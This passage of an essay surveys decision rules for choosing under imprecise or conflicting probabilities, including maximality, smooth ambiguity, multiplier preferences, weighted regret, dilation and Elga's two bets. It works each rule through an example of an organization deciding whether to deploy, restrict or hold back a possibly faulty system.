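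Vinding proposes that preference should come in degrees. One example of a measure is the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing restricting with holding back over the full interval from 0.02 to 0.30 gives 0.8/2.8, or 0.29 in favour of restricting. Ranking options by their midpoints is equivalent to using Hurwicz's rule with a weight of one half and, in this example, to maximizing expected utility at p = 0.16.

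With more than two extreme distributions, a midpoint ranking can violate independence, as one of the competition's judges objected. In the discussion, Vinding gave an example with four extreme distributions, under which option X is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, and option Y is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. X has the higher midpoint, 0 against −1. Adding the same background prospect to both, worth −1, −1, 1 and 1, changes X's range to −2 to 0 and Y's to −1 to 1. Y then has the higher midpoint, although the difference between X and Y is unchanged under every distribution. Vinding replied that such a reversal may be legitimate, because the background affects the two options' total expected outcomes differently. Maximality never reverses in this way, since it uses only the differences between options.

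DiGiovanni answered that indeterminacy would return under a graded rule, because if the ends of a range are very vague, so is its midpoint, and nobody can tell whether the midpoint is above or below zero. Vinding accepted that this can happen but expected it to affect far fewer choices. Another reply was that maximality concerns whether one option is at least as good as another, a yes-or-no question with no obvious place for degrees.

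Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* won first prize (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Thornley objected that maximality permits options that are not best under any distribution in the set, even though some mixture is better under every one of those distributions. Holding back when rebuilding is available is one such option. Thornley recommended excluding these options and choosing one that is uniquely best under some distribution.

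The judges' comments in *Results* say that a defender of maximality can doubt that anyone can identify these options in practice, or that a believer in imprecise probabilities has to prefer a lottery. One judge also thought that being best under some distribution is very weak support for an option, because the same option may be terrible under another. Deploying, for example, is the best option at 0.02 but loses 20 at 0.30. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, reported that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

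The deepest reply is that no member of the set counts for more than another. A commenter on Vinding's essay argued that a set arises because the evidence does not rank its members, so calling one an outlier or the rest a consensus assumes weights that nobody has justified. The same reasoning appears in an earlier exchange, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, about a forecast of 10% to 40%. If the reasons for the high and low figures have neither equal nor clearly unequal weight, nothing supports settling on 25%. The defender of maximality in that exchange did accept a midpoint for a coin whose bias is known only to lie in a certain range, because the possible biases can be treated alike in that case.

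Vinding replied that people who can distinguish plausible distributions from implausible ones can probably make finer distinctions too. Which side is right seems to depend on where the set came from. If the organization has only A's and B's reports and no record for either, it is believable that it cannot rank the probabilities in the set. But if it built the set from an audit of A's past reports, as in the earlier case where 3 of 60 were worthless, the audit supports an error rate of 5% more strongly than one of 12%. A rule that treats the two rates alike discards that evidence.

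## Rules that weigh some probabilities more than others

Likelihoods measure how strongly the audit of A's past reports supports each error rate. With 3 of 60 reports worthless, the likelihood of an error rate e is proportional to e³(1 − e)⁵⁷, which is about 0.18 times as large at 12% as at 5%. A credal set cannot represent this information, because each rate is either in the set or outside it. A single distribution over the rates can, but an expected-utility maximizer then averages the rates into one number. Other rules keep several distributions, as a credal set does, but attach a weight or a penalty to each.

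### Smooth ambiguity

The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published the smooth model of ambiguity in 2005. The agent computes an option's expected utility under each distribution it considers possible, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages:

V = Σ μᵢ φ(uᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the option's expected utility under distribution i, and μᵢ is the probability that distribution i is the right one. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximizes expected utility with the pooled probability. If φ is concave, low values of uᵢ count for more, so the agent dislikes options whose expected utility varies across the distributions.

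A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−x/L), where L is measured in units of utility and a smaller L means more aversion to ambiguity. Inverting φ gives the sure payoff that the agent finds exactly as good as the option:

c = −L ln Σ μᵢ exp(−uᵢ/L).

Restricting is worth 3.6 if A is right and −2 if B is right. With equal weights and L = 10, the average of exp(−0.36) and exp(0.2) is 0.9595, and −10 ln 0.9595 is 0.41.

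| Scale L | Deploy | Restrict | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (expected utility) | −6 | 0.80 | 0 | Restrict |
| 10 | −13.7 | 0.41 | 0 | Restrict |
| 2 | −18.6 | −0.73 | 0 | Hold back |
| Close to 0 (worst case) | −20 | −2 | 0 | Hold back |

The choice switches from restricting to holding back when L falls below about 4.6.

At L = 10, the organization deploys only if its weight on B is below 0.04, whereas an expected-utility maximizer deploys at any weight below 0.20. The weight at which it starts to hold back changes much less, from 0.64 to 0.58. This aversion counts most against deploying because the expected utilities of deploying under the two reports differ by 28, compared with 5.6 for restricting.

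In the model, the value of restricting also differs between a well-supported 0.16 and one that comes from averaging A's and B's estimates. Restricting is worth 0.80 if the organization knows that the probability of a fault is 0.16, but only 0.41 at L = 10 if it gives equal weight to 0.02 and 0.30.

Because L is an amount of utility, the size of the stakes can change the choice. At L = 8, restricting one system is worth 0.32. If the organization has two systems that are certain to share any fault, restricting both yields 8 or −32 and is worth −0.22, so the organization holds both back. Gamma-maximin never switches in this way, since doubling all payoffs doubles every lower expectation. The smooth model therefore better fits Ellsberg's cautious agent, who would bet pennies but not large sums on his best estimate. But someone has to choose L, and the evaluators' reports contain no information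 about it.

### A penalty for distance

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed multiplier preferences for policymakers who have one model of the economy and suspect that it is slightly wrong. The agent starts from a reference distribution P and imagines an adversary who can replace it with any distribution Q. The further Q is from P, the larger the penalty that the adversary has to pay. An option's value is

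min over Q of [Σ qᵢuᵢ + λ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)],

where uᵢ is now the payoff in state i, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that P and Q give to that state. The second sum, called relative entropy, is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. A large λ makes distortions expensive and indicates trust in P.

The minimum has a simple closed form. Let Z = Σ pᵢ exp(−uᵢ/λ), and let rᵢ = pᵢ exp(−uᵢ/λ)/Z. The rᵢ add up to 1, so they are probabilities. Taking logarithms gives

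uᵢ = −λ ln Z − λ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ).

Substituting this for uᵢ turns the expression in brackets into

−λ ln Z + λ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/rᵢ).

The remaining sum is the relative entropy between Q and the distribution r, so its smallest value is zero, at Q = r. The value of the option is therefore

−λ ln Σ pᵢ exp(−uᵢ/λ).

This is the exponential smooth formula with λ in place of L. If the "states" are "A is right" and "B is right", the two rules agree exactly. With λ = 10 and equal reference weights, the adversary responds to restricting by raising the weight on B from 0.50 to 0.64. This lowers the expected utility of restricting to 0.04, and adding the penalty of 0.38 gives a total of about 0.41, as before.

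An organization that mostly trusts A could instead use A's report as its reference distribution over "fault" and "no fault". It then deploys if λ is above about 47, restricts if λ is between about 4.8 and 47, and holds back if λ is lower. At λ = 10, the adversary raises the probability of a fault to 0.13 if the organization restricts, but to 0.998 if it deploys, in which case a fault means a loss of 90.

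An organization can judge λ by checking whether past data could have distinguished the adversary's distribution from the reference. Suppose engineers examined 60 comparable systems and found one fault. If the fault rate were 0.13, they would find one fault or none only about 0.2% of the time, so the organization would have good reason to use a λ above 10.

When the reference distribution is over faults, the formula ranks options exactly as expected utility does with payoffs −exp(−u/λ). This makes it hard to distinguish doubt about P from extra aversion to risk. An organization that had verified A's figure of 0.02 on a million systems but kept the same λ would be just as cautious as before. The formula does not adjust λ, so the organization has to raise it as its evidence improves.

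The penalty is most useful when the truth may lie outside the whole credal set. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses "ambiguity" only for uncertainty about which member of a set is correct, assuming that one of them is. An agent that doubts this assumption also faces misspecification. For example, the organization could keep the interval from 0.02 to 0.30 and penalize the adversary only for leaving it. With λ = 50, the worst case for restricting is then a fault probability of 0.39, and the value of restricting falls from −2 to −2.9.

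These refinements require extra inputs. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses Hurwicz's rule, under the name α-maxmin, because the rule needs only the set of probabilities, not a prior or a penalty function. The agent still has to choose the weight on the worst case.

### Weighted regret

Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1. An option's regret in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The agent averages this regret under each distribution, multiplies the average by the distribution's weight, and picks the option whose largest result is smallest:

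minimize, over options, the maximum over i of αᵢ × (expected regret under distribution i).

| Option | Regret if no fault | Regret if fault | Expected regret under A | Expected regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 90 | 1.8 | 27 |
| Restrict | 6 | 16 | 6.2 | 9 |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 | 9.8 | 7 |

If both reports have weight 1, the largest values are 27 for deploying, 9 for restricting and 9.8 for holding back, so the organization restricts. If A keeps a weight of 1 and B's weight is w, the largest value for deploying is 27w or 1.8, whichever is greater. The organization deploys when w is less than 0.23, because that value is then below the 6.2 for restricting. If B has a weight of 1 instead, the organization holds back when A's weight is below 0.92.

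The earlier calculation of minimax regret compared each option with the best option for a given probability of a fault, rather than for each state. Using that comparison for weighted regret hardly changes the first threshold, from 0.23 to 0.22, but lowers the second from 0.92 to 0.25. The second threshold is higher under Halpern and Leung's definition because they also count the regret of not knowing the state. Under their definition, even the best option has an expected regret of 7 under B, compared with 1.8 under A, so B's report has more influence. An organization using weighted regret should therefore choose between the two definitions, since they lead to different actions whenever B's weight is 1 and A's is between 0.25 and 0.92.

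The weights allow the agent to learn which distribution is better. In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs. Either one cupcake is broken or ten are, depending on the height of the stairs. Continuing has a utility of 10,000 if one cupcake is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back has a utility of 0 in either case, and checking the cupcakes first has a utility of 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are. With equal weights, the weighted regret rule selects checking.

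The robot then learns that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. Updating each distribution separately does not help, because one still gives probability 1 to there being one broken cupcake and the other to there being ten. Under likelihood updating, the robot also multiplies each distribution's weight by the probability that the distribution gave to the new evidence, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. The evidence had a probability of 0.9 with one broken cupcake and about 0.35 with ten, so the second weight falls to 0.39. Continuing now has a weighted regret of about 3,900, compared with 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues.

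The organization can do the same if it treats 0.02 and 0.30 as rival hypotheses about the fault rate of a family of systems. Each sound system that engineers find multiplies B's weight by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. The organization still restricts after four sound systems, when B's weight is 0.26, but deploys after five, when it is 0.19. If the sixth system is faulty, the ratio of B's weight to A's rises fifteenfold. B's weight becomes 1 and A's falls to 0.36, so the organization restricts again.

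As evidence accumulates, the weights of all but the best-fitting distribution approach zero, and the rule approaches expected utility. Halpern and Leung stress that this updating is appropriate only if the process generating the evidence is stable. If developers change their methods after each system, five sound systems are little evidence that the sixth is sound.

Even with weights, regret depends on the list of options. Gamma-maximin avoids this dependence, and Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro developed a similar weighted version of it. An agent that wants to use weights therefore does not have to accept regret.

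### Vague sources and conflicting ones

A and B gave precise reports that conflict. If they had both reported "between 0.02 and 0.30", an organization using the whole interval would have had the same credal set. *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* (Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2012) argues that people may reasonably react differently to these two situations, and that combining the reports before deciding hides the difference.

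Their rule has separate parameters for the two attitudes. The agent shrinks each expert's interval towards its midpoint, keeping a share θ of its width, and finds the option's lowest expected utility in each shrunken interval. If v₁ and v₂ are the results for two experts, the option's value is

(1 − α)(v₁ + v₂)/2 + α min(v₁, v₂).

A larger θ means more aversion to vagueness, and a larger α means more aversion to disagreement. When both are 1, the rule is Gamma-maximin over every probability that either expert allows and all mixtures of those probabilities.

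When A and B conflict, restricting is worth 0.8 − 2.8α, so the organization does not restrict if α is above 0.29. When both evaluators report the vague interval, restricting is worth 0.8 − 2.8θ. An organization with α = 0.4 and θ = 0.2 therefore does not restrict when the evaluators conflict, because restricting is worth −0.32, but does restrict when they agree on the interval, because it is then worth 0.24.

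Gajdos and Vergnaud prove that, for an agent with such preferences, a conflict is not always equivalent to a single report on which both experts agree. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 0 and the other gives it 1. With α = 0.4, the agent acts as if the probability were between 0.3 and 0.7. If θ = 0.2, no agreed interval can produce the same behavior, because it would have to be wider than 0 to 1. They conclude that expert panels might do better to report their disagreements than to produce a joint statement.

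The proof assumes that the agent has already assessed the experts and learns nothing about their reliability from what they report. This assumption suits a standing committee better than the organization, for which the conflict between A and B is a sign that one of them may be unreliable. The rule also treats both experts alike. Yang describes an alternative, dual-self aggregation, in which the agent's attitude to a disagreement can depend on the experts' credibility. For example, the agent may be more cautious when two trusted experts report 0.2 and 0.8 than when two less trusted experts do.

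### Experiments on conflicting advice

The psychologist Michael Smithson proposed in 1999 that people find two conflicting messages more disturbing than two vague ones that agree, even if both pairs are equally informative. His experiments, in which students judged verbal statements, supported this. Laure Cabantous tested the idea in 2007 with professional actuaries, using numerical probabilities. The actuaries tended to set higher premiums when experts conflicted than when experts agreed on a range.

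Gajdos and Vergnaud cite a further study of insurers, which Cabantous and colleagues published in 2011, as more evidence of conflict aversion. But Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker report in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012) that the same study found "no clear differences". Their account deserves some weight because Cabantous took part in both studies.

Baillon and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 61 engineering students in Paris repeatedly chose between a sure loss and a risk of a larger loss, usually €1,000. Two experts either agreed on a precise probability of the larger loss, agreed on a range of 20 percentage points, or gave the two ends of such a range as conflicting estimates. The midpoints of the ranges were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For each risk, the experimenters adjusted the sure loss until they found the amount the student considered equally bad.

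| Experts' reports on a loss of €1,000 | Mean equivalent sure loss |
|---|---|
| One says 0%, the other 20% | €102 |
| Both say 10% | €146 |
| Both say between 0% and 20% | €221 |

At this low probability the students preferred conflict to vagueness, the opposite of what Smithson's hypothesis predicts. At a midpoint of 90% they considered conflicting reports worse than vague ones. At the three midpoints in between, the study found no significant difference between the two.

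Baillon and colleagues explain this pattern by saying that people give extra weight to an expert who is certain. When the midpoint is 10%, one of the conflicting experts says the loss is impossible, and when it is 90%, one says the loss is certain. The second experiment, with 63 students in Rotterdam, also asked the students for their own probabilities. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the average answer was 91%, slightly but significantly above the midpoint. This supports the explanation, but a shift of one percentage point seems too small to account for much of the difference in choices.

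The losses in both experiments were hypothetical, and participants received a flat fee of €10 or €15. In the first experiment, they gave the same answer to a repeated question about 77% of the time. The results therefore do not establish a general aversion to conflict or vagueness. They do give organizations a practical reason to be careful, because if confident evaluators have more influence, an evaluator can gain influence by overstating its confidence.

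Such experiments don't establish how an organization should choose. The students also valued a known 10% risk of losing €1,000 at €146, well above its expected loss of €100, and the wider data showed that they overweighted small known probabilities. Few people would recommend this as a policy. The actuaries' higher premiums are easier to defend, but they may not reflect conflict aversion.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 systems that all have the same unknown probability of a fault. Expert A puts it at 0.02 and expert B at 0.30. If one of them is right, with equal chances, the expected number of claims is either 20 or 300, which gives an average of 160 and a standard deviation of 140. If both experts instead report the interval from 0.02 to 0.30, and the insurer considers every value in it equally likely, the average is still 160 but the standard deviation is only 81. An insurer that maximizes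 expected utility and dislikes risk would therefore charge more when the experts conflict than when they agree on the interval, even if it has no special attitude to disagreement.

Experiments can show that a rule does not describe how people behave, and organizations can use them to anticipate how managers will react to a split panel. The results would be evidence about how people should choose only if people kept to their choices after considering the arguments against them, as Savage did with Ellsberg's urns, and even then careful people might disagree.

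### Experts who are cautious themselves

Hervé Crès, Itzhak Gilboa and Nicolas Vieille studied a related problem in 2011, in which each expert already uses Gamma-maximin with their own set of probabilities. As Gajdos and Vergnaud summarize the result, suppose all the experts share the decision-maker's utilities and the decision-maker also uses Gamma-maximin. If the decision-maker respects the experts' unanimous preferences, an option's value must be

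the minimum over allowed weights of Σ wᵢ × (lowest expected utility in expert i's set).

In the earlier example, A allows fault probabilities from 0.01 to 0.12 and B from 0.08 to 0.40, so restricting is worth at least 1.6 according to A and at least −4 according to B. If each may have between 40% and 60% of the weight, the lowest weighted value is 0.4 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.76, and the organization does not restrict. It would restrict only if B's weight could not exceed about 29%.

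The formula looks much like Gajdos and Vergnaud's, but in their rule an expert's interval contains only information, and the agent decides how cautiously to treat it. Here, each set already includes the expert's own caution. If B widened its range to 0.40 to be safe, the organization adopts this safety margin and then adds its own by using the worst weights. An organization can avoid this double caution by asking its evaluators for evidence instead of recommendations.

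The problem is harder when the people consulted also want different things. Suppose one owner of the organization wants to deploy because she expects no fault, while another wants to deploy because he expects a fault and would earn money repairing it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" because differences in beliefs and tastes cancel out. It traces known impossibility theorems to the requirement that society respect this kind of agreement.

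Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, proves another impossibility result for people who differ in both beliefs and utilities. A planner who adds up everyone's utilities, but also wants protection against errors in their beliefs, must always adopt one person's beliefs rather than combine them. If this applied to A and B, the planner would never use 0.16. It might still restrict, but only as a precaution against errors in the report it had adopted, as in the multiplier example that started from A's 0.02. The theorem is a concern for public decisions in which people dispute both facts and aims, but less so for an organization that has its own utilities and consults evaluators only about the facts.

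### Weights and second-order probabilities

Critics of all these rules can object that a weight on a probability distribution is just a second-order probability, the probability that the distribution is the right one. An agent with such probabilities can use them to average the distributions, which gives 0.16 for A and B with equal weights, and then maximize expected utility. On this view, by assigning weights the agent has already made the judgement it said the evidence did not allow, and the extra function, penalty or regret only distorts its choice.

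Defenders of the smooth model accept the first half of the objection, since μ is explicitly a second-order probability, and reject only the averaging. They can argue that an equal chance of A or B being right differs from a fair coin toss, because the coin's probability has a physical basis and the organization's μ may be little more than a guess. But then the guess needs the same caution, and the model cannot represent doubt about μ. If the organization knows only that B's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, either restricting or holding back can be best at L = 10, depending on the weight.

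*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) builds a credal set from a second-order probability. The agent applies a concave function to the second-order probability and keeps every set of weights that does not exceed the resulting values. Suppose the function is the square root and A and B start with 0.5 each. Either may then have a weight of up to 0.71, so the probability of a fault is between 0.10 and 0.22, and under Gamma-maximin the organization holds back. A second-order probability is therefore compatible with cautious choice. The interval widens with more aversion to ambiguity and narrows with more data, so its width reflects the agent's attitude as well as the evidence.

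Halpern and Leung concede that, for a finite set, their weights can be rescaled into probabilities and that likelihood updating changes them as Bayes' rule would. In the example of the inspected systems, a Bayesian who began with equal probabilities for A and B would also restrict after four sound systems, deploy after the fifth, and hold back after a fault in the sixth. Halpern and Leung reply that the agent uses the weights differently when it chooses. If B's weight is 1 and A's is 0.8, an agent using weighted regret holds back, whereas one that averages gets a fault probability of 0.176 and restricts.

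The difference can make a choice more stable. In the original problem, a robot that maximizes expected utility checks when the two probabilities are equal, continues if the probability of one broken cupcake is 0.51, and goes back if the probability of ten is 0.51. Under weighted regret, the robot checks until one of the weights falls below about one half. This stability is useful if the initial weights are rough guesses. But it depends partly on the payoffs chosen for the example, and an expected-utility maximizer would lose little by choosing wrongly so close to a tie.

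A stronger reply applies when the set of hypotheses is infinite. An agent can give weight 1 to every fault probability from 0.02 to 0.30, and the weights stay at 1 if it restates the hypotheses as odds. A second-order distribution that is uniform over probabilities is not uniform over odds, so a Bayesian who wants to treat the hypotheses alike must first choose a scale. Likelihoods, such as those from the audit of A's reports, do not depend on the scale.

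That reply works only for weights that come from data. If the organization lowers B's weight to 0.2 on a hunch, it is making the same kind of judgement as a Bayesian who assigns a prior, and it needs the same justification. If it has no record for A or B, it can leave both weights at 1 and restrict, as it would under plain minimax regret.

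## Updating on reports and acting over several steps

The organization can wait for more evidence before acting on A's and B's reports, but it then has to revise its whole set of probabilities, usually by applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the set. Suppose the set is the interval from 0.02 to 0.30, and the inspection from the pooling example finds nothing wrong, a result 2.5 times as likely for a sound system as for an unsound one. The interval becomes 0.008 to 0.146. The lower expectation of restricting rises from −2 to 1.1, so under Gamma-maximin the organization now restricts instead of holding back.

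The inspection narrows the set because the organization knows how informative it is. A report of unknown reliability can have the opposite effect.

### Dilation

Suppose exactly half of a set of systems have a fault. An evaluator examines one of them and reports "fault" or "no fault". The report is correct with probability r, whether or not the system has a fault, and r could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of a "fault" report is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which is 0.5 for every r. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault is then r after a "fault" report and 1 − r after a "no fault" report. Since r can take any value, either report widens the organization's probability of a fault from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

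Statisticians call this dilation, which means that new evidence widens a probability interval whatever the evidence turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of it in 1993. Each distribution in the set updates normally, because for each r the two possible updated probabilities of a fault, r and 1 − r, average to 0.5. The interval widens because the report makes the probability of a fault depend on r. After hearing "fault", the organization knows that the system is faulty if and only if the evaluator was right, but it knows nothing about how often the evaluator is right.

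One can therefore defend the wide interval as an accurate description of what the organization knows. But the organization knew the fault rate before the report, and a report that may be worthless seems a poor reason to stop using that rate. A Bayesian who considered high and low values of r equally likely would keep the probability at 0.5.

### Paying not to listen

Dilation can lead to large losses. Suppose the probability of a fault is exactly 0.15 and r lies between 0.40 and 0.95. For each r, the probability of a fault becomes 0.15r/(0.85 − 0.7r) after a report of "fault" and 0.15(1 − r)/(0.15 + 0.7r) after a report of "no fault".

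| Report | Probability of a fault | Lower expectation, deploy | Lower expectation, restrict | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | −5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "Fault" | 0.105–0.770 | −67.0 | −11.4 | 0 |
| "No fault" | 0.009–0.209 | −10.9 | −0.19 | 0 |

Without a report, the organization restricts, which has an expected value of 1.0. After either report, Gamma-maximin leads it to hold back, which is worth 0. An organization that foresees this would give up as much as 1.0 in expected value to stop the evaluator from reporting.

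Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, due to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a final decision. An expected-utility maximizer can always ignore a report, so a free report cannot lower its expected utility. For example, an agent that considers all values of r from 0.40 to 0.95 equally likely would hold back a flagged system and restrict a cleared one, which raises its expected payoff from 1.0 to about 1.5.

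Knowing enough about the evaluator removes the problem. If an audit shows that r is at least 0.60, the probability of a fault is between 0.209 and 0.770 after "fault" and between 0.009 and 0.105 after "no fault". The organization then holds back flagged systems and restricts cleared ones, which is worth at least 1.08, so it gains by listening. If the audit shows only that r is at least 0.55, dilation is ruled out, because "fault" always raises the probability and "no fault" always lowers it, but listening still does not help. The organization chooses the same two actions, but their guaranteed value is only 0.79, which is 0.21 less than it can guarantee by not listening.

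### Choosing the whole plan in advance

The organization can avoid this loss by choosing a plan before it hears the report. With three actions and two possible reports, there are nine plans. Restricting flagged systems contributes 3.4 − 5.8r to the expected payoff, and restricting cleared ones contributes 5.8r − 2.4. Each contribution is negative for some values of r, but their sum is always 1.0. No plan guarantees more, since r may be 0.5, which would make the report uninformative. Gamma-maximin therefore selects "always restrict".

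Step-by-step choice gives a different answer because it uses a different worst-case value of r after each report, 0.95 after "fault" and 0.40 after "no fault". Only one value of r can be true, and the plan's worst case uses the same value for both reports.

But the plan requires commitment. If the evaluator reports "fault", the organization must restrict the system even though its updated set now allows an expected loss of 11.4. If the organization can reconsider, it will not restrict it. An agent that foresees its later choice but cannot bind itself can only refuse the report.

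A coin toss can cause the same reversal. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) adapts an example from Seidenfeld in which a bet pays 1 if a coin lands heads and some event happens, or if the coin lands tails and the event doesn't happen. The probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.5, and the probability of the event is between 0.25 and 0.75. Before the toss, the bet's lowest expected value is 0.45, so an agent using Gamma-maximin prefers it to a sure 0.4. After the toss, the lowest expected value is 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, so the agent prefers the sure 0.4.

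Some rules give the same answers in advance and step by step. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, start from the last choices in a decision tree, keep the actions that a rule allows there, build plans from those actions, and apply the rule again one step earlier. They prove that for maximality and E-admissibility this gives the same plans as comparing all complete plans at the outset. For Gamma-maximin and interval dominance, the two methods can give different plans.

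In this example, maximality allows restricting or holding back after "fault", and any of the three actions after "no fault", which leaves six plans. Comparing these plans at the start excludes always holding back, because always restricting is better by 1.0 at every r. But an agent that forgets this comparison and applies the rule again after the report finds holding back permitted in both cases, so it can still carry out the one plan it had excluded.

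Agents who use sets of probabilities can also value information. Huntley and Troffaes describe a walker who must decide whether to take a waterproof and can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. With exact probabilities, the newspaper is worth 1.2 units of utility. If the walker allows for 10% contamination and uses maximality, then as long as the newspaper costs less than 0.58, buying it and following the forecast is better under every distribution than not buying it. Above that price, maximality permits not buying it.

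Working backwards also takes much less computation. If ten evaluators each report "fault" or "no fault" and the agent has three actions to choose from, there are 1,024 possible patterns of reports and 3 to the power of 1,024 plans, too many to list. An agent working backwards first considers the three actions for each pattern and drops the bad ones. Huntley and Troffaes show that interval dominance remains a safe first filter when the agent works backwards.

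### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers conclude from problems like these that a perfectly rational agent assigns a single probability to every claim. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues for this with two bets. He first grants that imprecise probabilities look natural. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, no particular number seems right for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, though one might say it lies between 0.10 and 0.80.

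Now let p be the probability of some claim H. Someone offers the agent bet A and, immediately after it decides whether to accept, bet B. The agent knows that both offers are coming and that its opinion of H will not change between them. Its utility is linear in dollars.

| | H true | H false | Expected value | Range for p from 0.10 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
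| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent with a single probability accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. An agent that keeps the whole interval may refuse A because the bet could have a negative expected value, then refuse B for the same reason. It then gets nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed it $5. Elga considers refusing both bets irrational and argues that no acceptable rule for choosing with a set of probabilities rules this out.

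The same thing can happen to the organization. Suppose it keeps the interval from 0.02 to 0.30 and can take out two insurance contracts. The first pays 3 if there is no fault and costs 17 if there is one. The second pays 18 if there is a fault and costs 2 if there is none. Together they yield a sure gain of 1, but each alone has a negative lower expectation.

Levi accepted the consequence that troubles Elga, which is that a rational agent may refuse both bets. He held that such an agent need not use the same distribution from its set in two separate choices. Elga concedes that he has no further argument against someone who finds refusing both bets reasonable, and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly.

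A better reply is that the agent does not have to judge each bet alone. Elga counts Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, Gamma-maximin, among those that permit refusing both bets. But suppose the agent includes bet A in its total payoff when it considers bet B. If it has accepted A, adding B gives a sure 5, while keeping A alone could be worth as little as −5, so it accepts B. If it has refused A, it also refuses B and gets 0. An agent that looks one step ahead sees that accepting A leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so it accepts both bets without having to commit to them in advance.

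Under maximality and E-admissibility, an agent can end up refusing both bets unless it lets its refusal of A affect its later choice about B. In advance, the two rules exclude refusing both bets, because accepting both is better whatever p is. They do allow the agent to refuse A with the intention of accepting B. But once it has refused A, it chooses between B and nothing, and the rules permit either.

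Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend agents with imprecise probabilities on this ground, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that such agents can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, call the general idea of judging whole sequences "sequence holism" and point out that it requires agents to remember their past choices. This may be unrealistic for decisions that stretch over years or pass between departments. An expected-utility maximizer that updates by Bayes' rule avoids sure losses even if it forgets its past choices.

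Peden and colleagues raise a second difficulty, from the economist Peter Hammond. If past choices matter to the agent, it could include them in its preferences over outcomes, and Hammond gives further arguments leading from there back to expected utility. A defender of sequence holism has to say which of those steps to reject.

The agent could instead bet according to the midpoint of its interval, 0.45, and would then accept both bets. Elga objects that it would also value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. If the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it is too thin to justify that price. Elga originally wrote that an agent using midpoints bets just like one with precise probabilities. He later corrected this, crediting the philosopher Sarah Moss with an example in which no precise probabilities produce the same bets. The midpoint rule therefore loses much of the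 benefit of using a set of distributions and still lacks some of the consistency of using a single one.

In July 2026, someone on the EA Forum cited Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* as a reason not to worry about DiGiovanni's argument from indeterminate beliefs. Elga's argument from the two bets shows that an agent with a set of probabilities cannot treat every choice as if it were the only one, but not that the agent needs a single probability, since foresight or memory is enough to secure the $5.

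### Sets that fit the order of events

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified sets of probability distributions, which they called rectangular, for which Gamma-maximin gives the same answer step by step as in advance. A rectangular set contains every combination of an allowed distribution over the reports with an allowed distribution over the states after each report. The worst case for a whole plan therefore combines the worst case after each report with the worst probabilities for the reports.

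The organization's set is not rectangular, because the probability of hearing "fault" depends on the same r as the two updated probabilities. The probability of hearing "fault" is 0.85 − 0.7r, which lies between 0.185 and 0.57. To make the set rectangular, the organization has to ignore this dependence and allow every combination of values for the three probabilities. The highest probability of a fault is then 0.57 × 0.770 + 0.43 × 0.209 = 0.53, and the lowest is 0.185 × 0.105 + 0.815 × 0.009 = 0.03.

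An organization that adopts this larger set no longer has a reason to refuse the report, because it starts with an interval from 0.03 to 0.53 instead of the known fault rate of 0.15. It therefore gives up the 1.0 it could have had by restricting. The interval also depends on the information the organization expects to receive. If it never planned to consult the evaluator, it could keep the exact 0.15, even though consulting an evaluator cannot change whether the system is faulty.

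Rectangular sets make more sense when each stage has its own unknown cause. If two suppliers build two components and the organization knows of no connection between them, it has good reason to consider every combination of their possible fault rates. Here, a single unknown number applies to both branches, so treating it as two unknowns adds doubt that the organization does not have.

### Dropping distributions that predicted badly

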